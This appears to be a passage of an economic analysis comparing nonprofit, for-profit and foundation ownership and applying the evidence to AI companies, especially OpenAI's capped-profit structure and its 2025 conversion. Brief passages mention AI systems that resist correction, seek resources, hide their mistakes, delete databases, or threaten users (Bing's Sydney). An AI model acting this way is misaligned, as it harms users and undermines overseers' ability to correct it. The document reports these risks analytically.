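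Private nonprofit hospitals responded to the financial incentive as strongly as for-profit hospitals did. Both took in more of the poor patients whose treatment had become profitable, including patients whom public hospitals would otherwise have treated. Duggan concluded that the people running the nonprofits were no more altruistic than those running the for-profits.

Public hospitals responded much less to the subsidy. Duggan attributed this to their soft budget constraint, which means a government covers its hospital's losses and can also take its gains. Suppose a county hospital loses $10 million a year and the county makes up the difference. If the hospital then receives $3 million from the new programme, the county can cut its own payment to $7 million, leaving the hospital with no more money than before. Local governments in California did much the same, so their hospitals had little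 reason to pursue the subsidy. Duggan found no sign that the programme's extra spending improved the health of the poor.

Nonprofit hospitals behaved like for-profit ones, even though nonprofit ownership falls between for-profit and government ownership. They can't pay dividends, but they keep what they earn, and that seems to have been enough to make them act like companies. Government ownership weakened the financial motive, but it also let local politicians divert money intended for poor patients. A state-owned AI lab could face the same problem if legislators funded safety research and the treasury then cut the rest of the lab's budget by the same amount.

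Duggan's result is compatible with the evidence on unprofitable services, because he measured how hospitals changed when payments changed, while Horwitz and Nichols measured which services hospitals offered. A nonprofit can keep a loss-making psychiatric ward because its board believes in the service, and still pursue a new subsidy as eagerly as a for-profit hospital.

Capps, Carlton and David found no evidence in California data from 2001 to 2011 that nonprofit hospitals were more likely than for-profits to increase charity care or offer more unprofitable services when competition fell. If AI companies behaved the same way, a comfortable lead over rivals wouldn't by itself make a nonprofit-controlled company spend more on safety.

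### Pressure from rivals

How a nonprofit behaves may depend partly on its competitors. *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan 2002), a second study of the California subsidy, found that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the subsidy where more of the nearby hospitals were for-profit. Differences in how short of money the hospitals were didn't explain the pattern. An earlier version of the paper found that nonprofits' governing boards also varied between markets, in a way that suggested for-profit rivals made nonprofits more interested in profit.

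Horwitz and Nichols (2011), in *Rural Hospital Ownership*, also found that rural nonprofit hospitals with more for-profit competitors offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. But these nonprofits responded less than for-profits to changes in a service's profitability, so Duggan's finding that the two respond equally may not hold everywhere.

Ronald and colleagues report the same pattern in nursing homes. Some nonprofits start to put revenue ahead of quality in areas where for-profits dominate. Care is generally better in areas dominated by nonprofit and public homes, including in the for-profit homes there. Some of this difference may arise because companies probably prefer to open where patients are profitable to treat. Even so, a nonprofit's behaviour appears to depend on its competitors as well as its charter.

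Nonprofits seem slower than companies to scale back. Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan studied how hospitals changed their capacity when local demand fell. For-profits responded most, followed by public hospitals and religious nonprofits, and secular nonprofits responded least. This fits the complaint that money gets stuck in the nonprofit sector. It also suggests that taking away the owners' profits doesn't make managers more willing to shrink what they run, which safety might sometimes require of an AI company.

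### Before and after a change of owner

Another approach is to follow the same organisation through a change of owner. This keeps lasting differences between organisations, such as their location, out of the comparison, but it can't show why the owner changed.

In *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, Frank Sloan found that when government or nonprofit hospitals in the United States became for-profit, deaths in hospital didn't change but pneumonia complications became more common. Other research he reviewed found more deaths after discharge, which a study that counted only deaths in hospital would have missed.

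Ronald and colleagues report that nursing homes in the United States and Sweden got worse on some measures after becoming for-profit. Homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but they had started improving before the switch, so at least part of the improvement must have had another cause, perhaps new managers who also wanted a new legal form. Earlier problems could likewise explain the declines after conversion to for-profit ownership, since an owner is more likely to sell a home that is already in trouble.

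Larger changes can follow when a government gives up control. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) covers 258 American public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. According to SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, admissions fell by 8.5%, full-time staff by 8% and employed physicians by 30%, while nursing staff were unaffected. The hospitals became more profitable and cost less to run, but they treated fewer people, including fewer poor patients on Medicaid. Hybrids are supposed to soften this trade-off between private efficiency and public purpose.

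### Foundations that control large companies

Foundations that control businesses, such as Carlsberg's, are a closer model for a company like OpenAI than nonprofit hospitals, which have no outside shareholders. Researchers call these foundations industrial foundations, and they are most common in northern Europe. According to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company called Novo Holdings. Other investors own publicly traded shares in the drug company.

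Studies of profits, growth and stock-market value have found that foundation-owned companies do on average no worse than others, and sometimes slightly better, although in theory having no owner to watch the managers should make them wasteful. Steen Thomsen (2018) reviewed research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* and concluded that foundation ownership was financially sustainable.

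*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish foundations kept control of their companies for longer than other kinds of owner did. Their companies also replaced managers less often, borrowed less, and tended to survive longer.

The foundations also fund a great deal of research. *Industrial Foundations and Danish Society* (2012) put their donations at about 0.5% of Denmark's GDP, most of it for research. These donations usually come from dividends and are separate from the companies' own research spending, which is harder to credit to the foundations. Novo Nordisk spends heavily on research, but so do drug companies with ordinary shareholders.

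Selection probably explains much of the difference in survival. Founders give foundations companies that are worth preserving, so foundation-owned companies start with an advantage over the average firm. These founders may also have been unusually patient, and might have run their companies the same way without a foundation. Ownership is stable partly because many charters commit the foundation to keeping the company. No one has found an equivalent of the distance method for foundations, so the share of the difference that selection explains is unknown.

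Low borrowing looks more like an effect of foundation ownership itself. A foundation that relies on one company for its income can't easily put in new capital, and it could lose control if it sold shares to outsiders. So it has good reason to avoid debts that might bankrupt the company.

Selection is also a weaker objection to the evidence on profits. Foundations have controlled some of these companies for generations, and if they were as negligent as theory predicts, bad management should have erased any early advantage by now. The main worry is that the worst-run companies may have failed and dropped out of the data. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that foundation control routinely ruins companies.

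Much of this research comes from a small group that foundations helped to pay for. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2012), which called the literature sparse, lists the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations among its funders, and Copenhagen Business School records that the Novo Nordisk Foundation endowed Thomsen's chair. The grants guaranteed the researchers' independence. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* argues that foundation ownership can improve a company's environmental and social record, but only with exceptional leadership and robust governance. That leaves it unclear how much of any improvement is due to the ownership rather than the people.

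### What could carry over to AI

The findings about incentives and competition are most likely to apply to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with ordinary corporations for customers, staff and computing power, so they resemble a nonprofit hospital surrounded by for-profit ones. The hospital studies suggest this competition will make them behave more like their rivals. The private-equity study gives reason to worry about investors who expect high returns quickly, although a controller who doesn't share in those returns might resist such investors.

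Nonprofit nursing homes are better on average, but this is much weaker evidence about how ownership affects rare disasters. Researchers could detect a 2% difference in hospital deaths only because they had data on tens of millions of patients. Suppose ten AI companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a better form of ownership would halve that risk. Over ten years, there's about a 90% chance of no catastrophe under the worse form and a 95% chance under the better one. Most likely, there would be no catastrophe under either form, and the record would not show that one was twice as dangerous.

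The victims also differ. A nursing home that cuts staff mainly hurts its own residents, whose families can complain and whose bedsores inspectors can count, while an AI company's worst harms could fall on people who have never dealt with it. The closest parallels in these studies are needless hospital transfers and unprofitable services. Nonprofits made fewer of those transfers and offered more of those services. But keeping a psychiatric ward open costs a hospital far less than holding back a major model might cost an AI company, so this is weak evidence about what a nonprofit would do with billions of dollars at stake.

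Industrial foundations have controlled large companies for decades while outsiders held shares in them, but this doesn't show that a nonprofit can keep control of a company growing as fast as an AI developer. A brewery can buy new equipment out of its profits and keep its debts low, while frontier AI companies have had to raise enormous sums from investors, who can ask for a say in return. Foundation-owned companies are also well regarded partly because they last a long time. An AI company could last just as long and still release a dangerous model, so it matters more whether its controller would give up profits to prevent that, which the studies of survival and profitability don't measure.

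## Whether AI safety is a case of contract failure

Contract failure theory applies to frontier AI only if someone pays for safety but cannot judge whether they are getting it. Such buyers would reward a developer for limiting its profit motive, and the added revenue could cover the cost of safer ownership. Without such buyers, someone else has to bear that cost. The possible buyers are paying users, donors, staff, governments and the public.

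### Who might be the deceived buyer

Paying users see very little of what happens inside an AI company. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only the developers have the logs of how people use their models, the reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. A user can tell whether a chatbot's answer helped her, but not whether the company skipped a test for dangerous abilities. She probably doesn't look to the company's legal form for reassurance, though. Hwang and Lund doubt that even people choosing a hospital pay much attention to whether it is a nonprofit, and a chatbot subscription is a far smaller decision. If ChatGPT disappoints her, she can easily switch to Claude, which gives companies a reason to please her, but only in ways she notices.

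Donors fit the theory much better. Hansmann (1996) still applied it to them in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, but he had come to doubt that it applied to nonprofits that live on fees. He thought the only clear case where customers had needed the form was savings banking in the early nineteenth century. A donor who gives to an AI lab to benefit humanity can't check whether humanity benefited. She relies on the ban on distributing profits, and she can reward a lab she trusts by giving again.

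Staff know more about a company than any outsider, but a newly hired safety researcher can't know whether the executives will act on her findings two years later. Glaeser and Shleifer extended their argument to employees like her. People who spend years learning skills that only one employer needs may prefer a nonprofit, which gains less by breaking its promises to them. Staff can also reward trustworthiness through their choice of employer. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect a company with a good reputation for safety to find it easier to hire the best people.

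Paying staff in company stock complicates this, because it makes them investors too. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), a law journal article, shows that OpenAI's employees held a financial interest in its earlier capped-profit company alongside outside investors. An engineer whose savings depend on the next launch loses money if the company delays it, even if she cares a great deal about safety.

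Governments also buy AI, and they can't fully monitor what they buy. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that governments that are bad at monitoring contracts will deal mainly with nonprofits. But a government doesn't have to rely on a supplier's legal form, because it can pass a law and send inspectors. It also may not want a cautious supplier. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A commentary on LexBlog noted that OpenAI, which had the more elaborate mission structure, did not visibly resist the government's demands, and it attributed the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders.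 One dispute involving two companies is weak evidence about corporate form in general, but it does show that a large customer can punish a developer for the restraint that a trustworthy form is supposed to protect.

The public has the most at stake but the least influence over the company. People who never use AI can't observe the safety tests, can't avoid depending on them, and have no payments to withhold. They can vote for politicians who promise to regulate the company, but that is a different remedy from buying from a more trustworthy seller.

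### Harm to people who aren't customers

A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the company that caused it, which makes it an externality. Better information would cure contract failure, but it would not be enough to cure an externality. Suppose an honest auditor could publish everything about a product. The manufacturer that ordered a Finnish safety manual from Larch would learn that nobody had checked the translation, and would switch to another supplier. But many of Larch's customers would still buy its March software release after reading that it would do $2 million of harm to strangers.

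Even customers who minded would have little reason to pay for prevention. If Larch has 10,000 customers, the $400,000 cost of the extra tests comes to $40 per customer. One customer's $40 wouldn't delay the release, so she would pay more without making the strangers any safer. People who use AI are in the same position, although a catastrophe might hurt them too. Each would pay the full higher price for a more careful developer and get a tiny share of the protection.

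Glaeser and Shleifer's model shows how this affects a founder's choice. Quality now means protection for outsiders, so m, the amount buyers deduct from the price for each missing unit of quality, is 0. The full-quality price (z = 8), the founder's guilt (b = 1) and the value of perks (d = 0.5) are unchanged, and full quality is 2.

Both kinds of founder now sell at 8. The for-profit founder stops at quality 1 and keeps a surplus of 7.5, less guilt worth 1, which leaves 6.5. The nonprofit founder delivers full quality and has a surplus of 6, but can take it only as perks worth 3. The founder therefore chooses the for-profit form. When buyers cared enough to make m = 4, the same founder chose to be a nonprofit.

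The gap widens as the product becomes more valuable:

| Price (z) | For-profit founder's payoff | Nonprofit founder's payoff | Gain from being for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 78.5 | 39 | 39.5 |
| 800 | 798.5 | 399 | 399.5 |

A higher price increases the profits a founder gives up by choosing the nonprofit form, but it doesn't increase the guilt. At a price of 80, the founder would choose the nonprofit form only if buyers paid a for-profit seller about half as much as a nonprofit one. The model therefore predicts that founders will leave the nonprofit form as potential profits grow.

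OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to capped returns and then to ordinary stock fits the prediction. But OpenAI says it changed because it needed capital, whereas the founder in the model needs no investors. Both explanations predict the move, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

In the model, the nonprofit form still benefits outsiders. At every price in the table, the nonprofit founder gives strangers twice as much protection as the for-profit one, even though nobody pays her for it. The ban weakens the temptation to skimp whoever the victim is, provided the founder feels some guilt about that victim. But when m = 0, she gets no commercial reward for accepting the ban. A founder might still accept it to bind a less scrupulous successor, whom the model leaves out, or a law might require it.

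Such a company would then have to survive competition. In the model, full quality costs 2 to produce and the for-profit founder's quality costs 0.5. A for-profit rival could cut its price to 1 and still make money, while the nonprofit would lose 1 on every sale at that price unless a donor made up the difference.

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that ordinary corporations are badly suited to restraining themselves for society's benefit. The law gives safety-minded managers some leeway, but legal norms and business practice push them towards profit. That is a good reason to change a developer's incentives, but it supports liability, regulation or public ownership at least as well as it supports nonprofit ownership.

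### People who pay on behalf of others

Donors do pay to protect strangers, so the objection goes too far if it implies that nobody does. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. According to another Lawfare article, it committed itself to a specific purpose in return for benefits such as tax exemption. OpenAI had no chatbot to sell then, and its donors were paying for research that was supposed to benefit everyone, which is close to Hansmann's example of medical research. In the model's terms, z was small and m was large, which are the conditions under which a founder chooses the nonprofit form.

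Those conditions didn't last. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that donations fall one for one as a nonprofit finds other income, because donors expect their gifts to make less difference. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Threatening to withhold $10 million would give a donor little influence over a company of that size.

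The ban also could not guarantee early donors that the research would make the world safer. A donor who gave because she feared powerful AI may have helped bring it about sooner.

The other part of the reply concerns business customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT. Many of their employers handle confidential records or answer to regulators, and will pay more for a product that doesn't embarrass them. How much this helps the public depends on the kind of harm.

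### Leaks, misuse and loss of control

Data leaks come closest to contract failure. A law firm that pastes a client's files into a chatbot can't inspect the developer's security, and it may learn of a weakness only after the files have leaked. The firm cares a lot about security, so m is high. But it has remedies that a nursing-home resident lacks. It can demand an outside audit, write damages into the contract, or move to a competitor with a better record. Ordinary software companies sold secure storage on these terms long before chatbots existed, so customers don't need a nonprofit to get it. The public also benefits, since some of the defences that protect a client's files may also stop a thief from stealing the model.

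Misuse reverses the model because the paying customer may be the one doing the harm. A fraudster writing fake job offers prefers an AI model with weak safeguards, so m is negative for him, and a more careful developer loses his subscription. Honest customers don't suffer directly from his fraud, though some may avoid a company that is often in the news for helping criminals.

Developers still have commercial reasons to prevent some misuse. Delaney and colleagues studied research on robustness, which aims to make a model behave acceptably on unfamiliar inputs, including those that attackers design to bypass its safeguards. Such work can make it harder to extract instructions for a biological weapon. It also helps companies sell AI for high-stakes uses and avoid embarrassments like the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose alter ego, Sydney, threatened users. Because the same work protects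 both customers and strangers, customers pay for the protection of both.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developer didn't intend and people can't stop it. Customers will pay to avoid mild forms, such as an agent that deletes a database or hides its mistakes, because buyers notice these failures. The extreme form, in which a system acquires resources and resists correction, might not show up in ordinary use before it did irreparable harm. Delaney and colleagues found that companies had much weaker incentives to prevent this form. Work on power-seeking did little for a company's reputation while the danger seemed remote, was hard to turn into regulation, and could make a product less useful by limiting how persistently it pursued a goal.

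Delaney and colleagues also counted the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer, and 10 were about robustness. Three were about power-seeking, and none was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. This fits the idea that companies study the safety problems their customers notice. But the count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work. Two of the three companies already had hybrid forms, so the count can't show how an ordinary corporation would have differed. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Delaney and colleagues thought its values and history might be the reason.

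Universities are a useful comparison because they have no shareholders. Strauss and colleagues reviewed research on safety and reliability up to March 2025 and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical advice. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives. But the share was only 6% at six leading American universities, all nonprofit or public. Academics lack the companies' data, which may explain some of this, but removing shareholders isn't enough to direct research towards the problems that matter most to the public.

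Customers therefore pay for protection against harms that are frequent and visible and that fall partly on them. A company could protect them very well from these harms and still be careless about the risk of a catastrophe, and no one could tell from its sales figures.

### Ambition, prestige and the need to be first

The ban on distributing profits removes only one reason to hurry. The people who run a nonprofit lab can still want to be famous, to run a huge organization, or to be the ones who build the most important technology of their lifetimes.

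Joseph Newhouse's *Toward a Theory of Nonprofit Institutions* (1970) models a hospital that only has to cover its costs and whose managers want it to be both large and excellent. A similar model shows how a nonprofit AI lab could be more dangerous than a for-profit one. Suppose a lab with s data centres makes a yearly surplus of 12s − s² billion dollars, because each new centre brings in less than the last. Investors would want 6 centres, which earn the largest possible surplus of $36 billion. Nonprofit managers who care only about size would build 12, where the surplus falls to zero. If the danger to outsiders is proportional to the lab's size, the nonprofit would be twice as dangerous as the company.

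Managers who care about quality might stop at 6 and spend the whole $36 billion on making their models better. Depending on what they mean by better, they could spend it on safety research or on a model that beats every competitor on difficult tests. The law on distributing profits permits both uses.

Hansmann uses two hospitals, each with $100 million in assets, to show how a nonprofit can outgrow a more efficient rival. The investor-owned hospital earns 7.5% after tax, just enough to satisfy its investors, so it has no reason to expand. The nonprofit is badly run and earns only 3%, but it has no investors to satisfy, so it can put the 3% into new buildings every year and may eventually drive its rival out of business. Hansmann thinks managers of both kinds of firm are inclined towards "empire building", and that the nonprofit form does very little to check it.

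Prestige can also be added to Glaeser and Shleifer's model by subtracting it from b, as with effort. Suppose each unit of quality that a founder skips lets her release sooner and brings prestige worth 0.8. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, the for-profit founder delivers quality 0.2 and the nonprofit founder 0.4, out of a possible 2. The ban on distributing profits still doubles quality, but only to a fifth of the maximum.

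Concern about safety can give a lab a reason to race. Suppose Ben runs a nonprofit lab that is slightly ahead of its only rival in building a far more powerful model. He thinks his model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if he releases it now, and a 3% chance if he tests it for six more months. If the rival gets there first, he thinks the chance is 10%. He has an 80% chance of being first if he releases now, but only 40% if he waits.

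Risk if he releases now: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

Risk if he waits: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 10% = 7.2%

On these numbers, humanity is better off if Ben hurries. If the rival's model were only as risky as his own untested one, at 5%, the total risk would be 5% if he hurried and 4.2% if he waited, so he should wait. He should hurry only if the rival's risk is above 7%. Ben has no financial stake in the decision, but he can't judge well how careless his rival is, and the rival may be making the same calculation about him.

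Anthropic made a milder version of this argument publicly in 2023, when it explained its trust. It said that effective safety research depended on building frontier models, and that it had to be a viable company to encourage a "race to the top" among developers. The argument may well be correct, but it also gives a company with a safety mission a reason to keep up with its rivals. Directors cannot use rules about who receives the profits to determine when that reason no longer applies.

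### Training costs more than donors give

Hansmann thinks the inability to sell shares is probably one reason why nonprofits expand more slowly than companies when demand rises quickly. In AI the difference is very large. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to figures Stan reported, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. A gift of $1 billion would have covered about eleven days of that spending. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment company SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

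Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power, then raised the target to $856 billion in a July presentation. Its projected cash burn, the amount by which its spending will exceed its income, had fallen but was still $278 billion.

Even the largest charitable commitments would cover only a small part of the cost of computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* describes a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to health programmes, disease research and resilience to AI, which is about 3% of the July figure for computing power. The money also flows in the opposite direction from 2015, since the foundation plans to pay for its charitable work with income from the company. Borrowing alone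 can't fill the gap, because lenders want interest every year and the company may not have spare cash for a long time.

The economist Patrick Warren surveyed several studies in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* and concluded that nonprofits act more like for-profit firms as their finances get worse. He reasons that the first few dollars of profit keep an organization running, so they are worth nearly as much to a nonprofit as to anyone else. In the model, d is close to 1 for a lab that may not be able to pay for next year's computing power, and the ban then has almost no effect on how carefully the lab tests.

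*Public Benefit and Private Profit* describes OpenAI as holding that it can't achieve its charitable purpose without more private profit than the law on tax-exempt charities allows. The figures support this if the purpose requires training frontier models. Someone who thought others would build those models anyway could pursue the same purpose by studying or testing them, which donors could afford to fund.

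Contract failure theory is a fairly good argument for nonprofit safety testers. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a motive to design safety tests that are easy to pass, and that outside testers may go easy on the companies that pay them. Readers of a test report can't easily tell whether the tester was strict, so they have good reason to prefer one funded by donors or a government, much as diamond buyers rely on a nonprofit's certificates.

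A government could pay for training frontier models with taxes instead of selling shares. Hansmann observed that governments sometimes found it easier to expand a service through their own institutions than by encouraging nonprofits to grow. A private developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to offer investors some of the profits, and the practical question is how much to offer.

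## Capped returns: OpenAI's investor terms from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI was a capped-profit company from March 2019, when it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors, until October 2025, when those investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. OpenAI (2019) explained that it knew of no existing legal structure that properly balanced raising capital with serving its mission.

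### How a cap works

A cap is a partial nondistribution constraint, which applies only once investors have received a fixed multiple of what they put in. Suppose an investor puts in a sum I under a cap of k, and her share of the company would pay her V if there were no cap. The payoffs are:

Investor: min(V, kI)

Nonprofit: V − min(V, kI)

The investor gets V or kI, whichever is smaller, and the nonprofit gets the rest. If k is 1.5, investing is much like making a loan that the company repays only if it succeeds, but if k is 10,000, it is practically the same as owning ordinary stock. Elon Musk made a similar point in 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that with a "super high" cap the company was "really a for-profit" (Fortune, 2026).

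Suppose Larch becomes a capped-profit company controlled by Ben's nonprofit, and Carla invests $1 million with a cap of 100 times. Her prospects are:

| Outcome | Chance | Carla without a cap | Carla with the cap | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Success | 49% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Jackpot | 1% | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| Expected value | | $14.9 million | $5.9 million | $9 million |

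The cap affects Carla in only one case in a hundred, but it cuts her expected return by about 60%, because most of that return came from the very large payoff in that case.

In the other 99 cases, Carla has the same interests as any shareholder. If Larch is on course for the $10 million outcome and saves money by skipping safety tests, she gains as much from the saving as she would without a cap. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form works by making every dollar of surplus worth less to the person in charge. Under a cap, each dollar keeps its full value to the investor until she reaches the limit, so the cap does not restrain a company that is far below it.

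Carla also has a strong reason to get the cap removed. At the start, removing it would be worth $9 million to her, nine times what she invested. If Larch does well and the chance of a jackpot rises to 10%, removing it would be worth $90 million. Investors will therefore push hardest against a cap when the nonprofit is most likely to benefit from it.

### What OpenAI promised its investors

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. Each investor's limit was negotiated in advance. A TechCrunch article suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved much the same. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round.

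OpenAI has published little about the later terms. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, collected what outsiders knew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors. In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 7 times would reach 43 times after ten years. OpenAI had also said that it would cap employees' returns, but the post could not establish how their equity worked.

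*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the terms, based on documents that *Fortune* had seen. Once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would also receive 49%, until they had made about $150 billion. When each group reached its limit, its share would pass to the nonprofit.

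Microsoft's limit comes to about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's "single digits". The two 49% shares left the nonprofit only 2% of profits until one of the groups reached its limit. On these terms, OpenAI would have had to earn more than $300 billion before both groups reached their limits. Its projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, and its projected loss was $544.5 million.

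In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, called the cap neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return. The cap limited what OpenAI could pay Microsoft as an investor, but not what it could pay Microsoft as a supplier. When the cap ended, OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

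### Whether the cap protected the public

The cap did not fund public benefit while it lasted, as supporters could have hoped it would, because the nonprofit's larger share depended on profits that OpenAI never made. For example, the nonprofit could not have paid for safety research in 2023 with a claim on profits that might arrive in 2040.

A cap can discourage gambling, but only when the possible payoff exceeds the cap. Suppose Larch can follow a steady plan that is certain to pay Carla $20 million, or a reckless one with a 5% chance of paying her $1 billion and a 95% chance of paying nothing. Without a cap, she prefers the reckless plan because it is worth $50 million to her on average. A $100 million cap reduces that average to $5 million, so she prefers the steady plan. But if the reckless plan instead offers a 30% chance of $90 million, it is worth $27 million with or without the cap,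 so she still prefers it.

The money above the cap can also tempt the nonprofit. Ben's nonprofit gets nothing from the steady plan. The plan with a 5% chance of $1 billion gives it a 5% chance of $900 million, or $45 million on average. The cap has moved the reward for gambling from Carla to Ben, who controls Larch. He can't keep the money himself, but he may want it badly for the nonprofit's work.

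A fixed multiple also gives investors no reason to be patient. An investor who makes 100 times her money in ten years earns about 58% a year, compared with 26% if it takes twenty. Once her share is sure to reach the cap, waiting only delays her payment. The reported 20% annual rise in the cap would have reduced this problem by raising the limit for investors who waited, but it would have left less money for the nonprofit.

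The best argument for the cap was that OpenAI might achieve its goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what an educated person can do. Altman said a company that did so might capture almost unimaginable wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised that in such a case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the finance columnist Matt Levine that the caps added up to about $272 billion. He also quotes a calculation, which he considers silly, that AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. If it were right, capped investors would have received less than 1% of the total.

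Taxes might not achieve this, since the investors could live in one country and the people who lost their jobs in another. Still, the cap would have sent the money to a single nonprofit, whose board would have decided what "the world" received. The promise was also useful only if the cap was still in place when the company became that valuable.

A cap also doesn't determine who makes the decisions. If Ana elected Larch's directors and had a capped return, she could still release the product in March without the extra tests. OpenAI's founding documents gave the nonprofit control in a separate provision, but major decisions, including changes to the company's structure, also needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, according to the internal memo from June 2019 that GeekWire describes, so it had an effective veto. It had no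 seat on the board, but OpenAI could not replace the cap without its consent.

### Exchanging the cap for shares

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped structure. Investors had considerable leverage by then. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* predicted that other investors would give up a claim to get back $26.6 billion in exchange for uncapped shares.

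The timing fits Carla's example. In January 2023, OpenAI had a reported valuation of $29 billion and the limits on investors' returns totalled hundreds of billions, so investors were unlikely to reach them soon. By October 2025 its valuation was $500 billion, and the limits were close to restricting what investors could earn.

Microsoft received about 27% of the new uncapped stock, worth $135 billion, for an investment that RTÉ put at $13.8 billion. Even if it had recovered its original investment on top of the $92 billion profit in Kahn's account, it would have received only about $105 billion, spread over many years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the $92 billion figure in court in 2026, and GeekWire reported that he said the return could as easily have been zero. That risk justified a high multiple in 2019 or 2023, but it was a weaker reason to raise the limit in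 2025, after the investment had succeeded.

Staff also gained, including Brockman, who testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Uncapped stock also made it easier for OpenAI to list its shares, so investors could sell them to the public.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, in exchange for its claim on everything above the cap. Negotiations had raised the value of its stake. Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, and in September OpenAI's chair announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that it would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025).

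The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later on set terms. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive shares under the warrant if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation will receive, but OpenAI has not published how many.

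### Whether the price was fair

Suppose Levine's estimate was right and investors could collect $272 billion before the rest went to the nonprofit. Ignoring the nonprofit's 2% share and the warrant, the old and new claims compare as follows:

| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $353 billion | $81 billion | $92 billion |
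| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2,728 billion | $780 billion |

The new stake is better if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $370 billion, and worse if it ends up worth more. During the negotiations, Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated the company's value at $353 billion, at which the exchange looks about even. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated between $122 billion and $177 billion. But the deal closed at a valuation of $500 billion, which supports the critics because the new stake is worse at that value.

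Uncertainty strengthens their case. If OpenAI has a 25% chance of being worth $2 trillion and a 75% chance of being worth nothing, its average value is still $500 billion, but the nonprofit's old claim is worth $432 billion on average and its new stake $130 billion. The nonprofit gave up the part of the company that pays off in extreme success, where much of an AI company's value lies. Mowshowitz estimates the loss at more than $250 billion.

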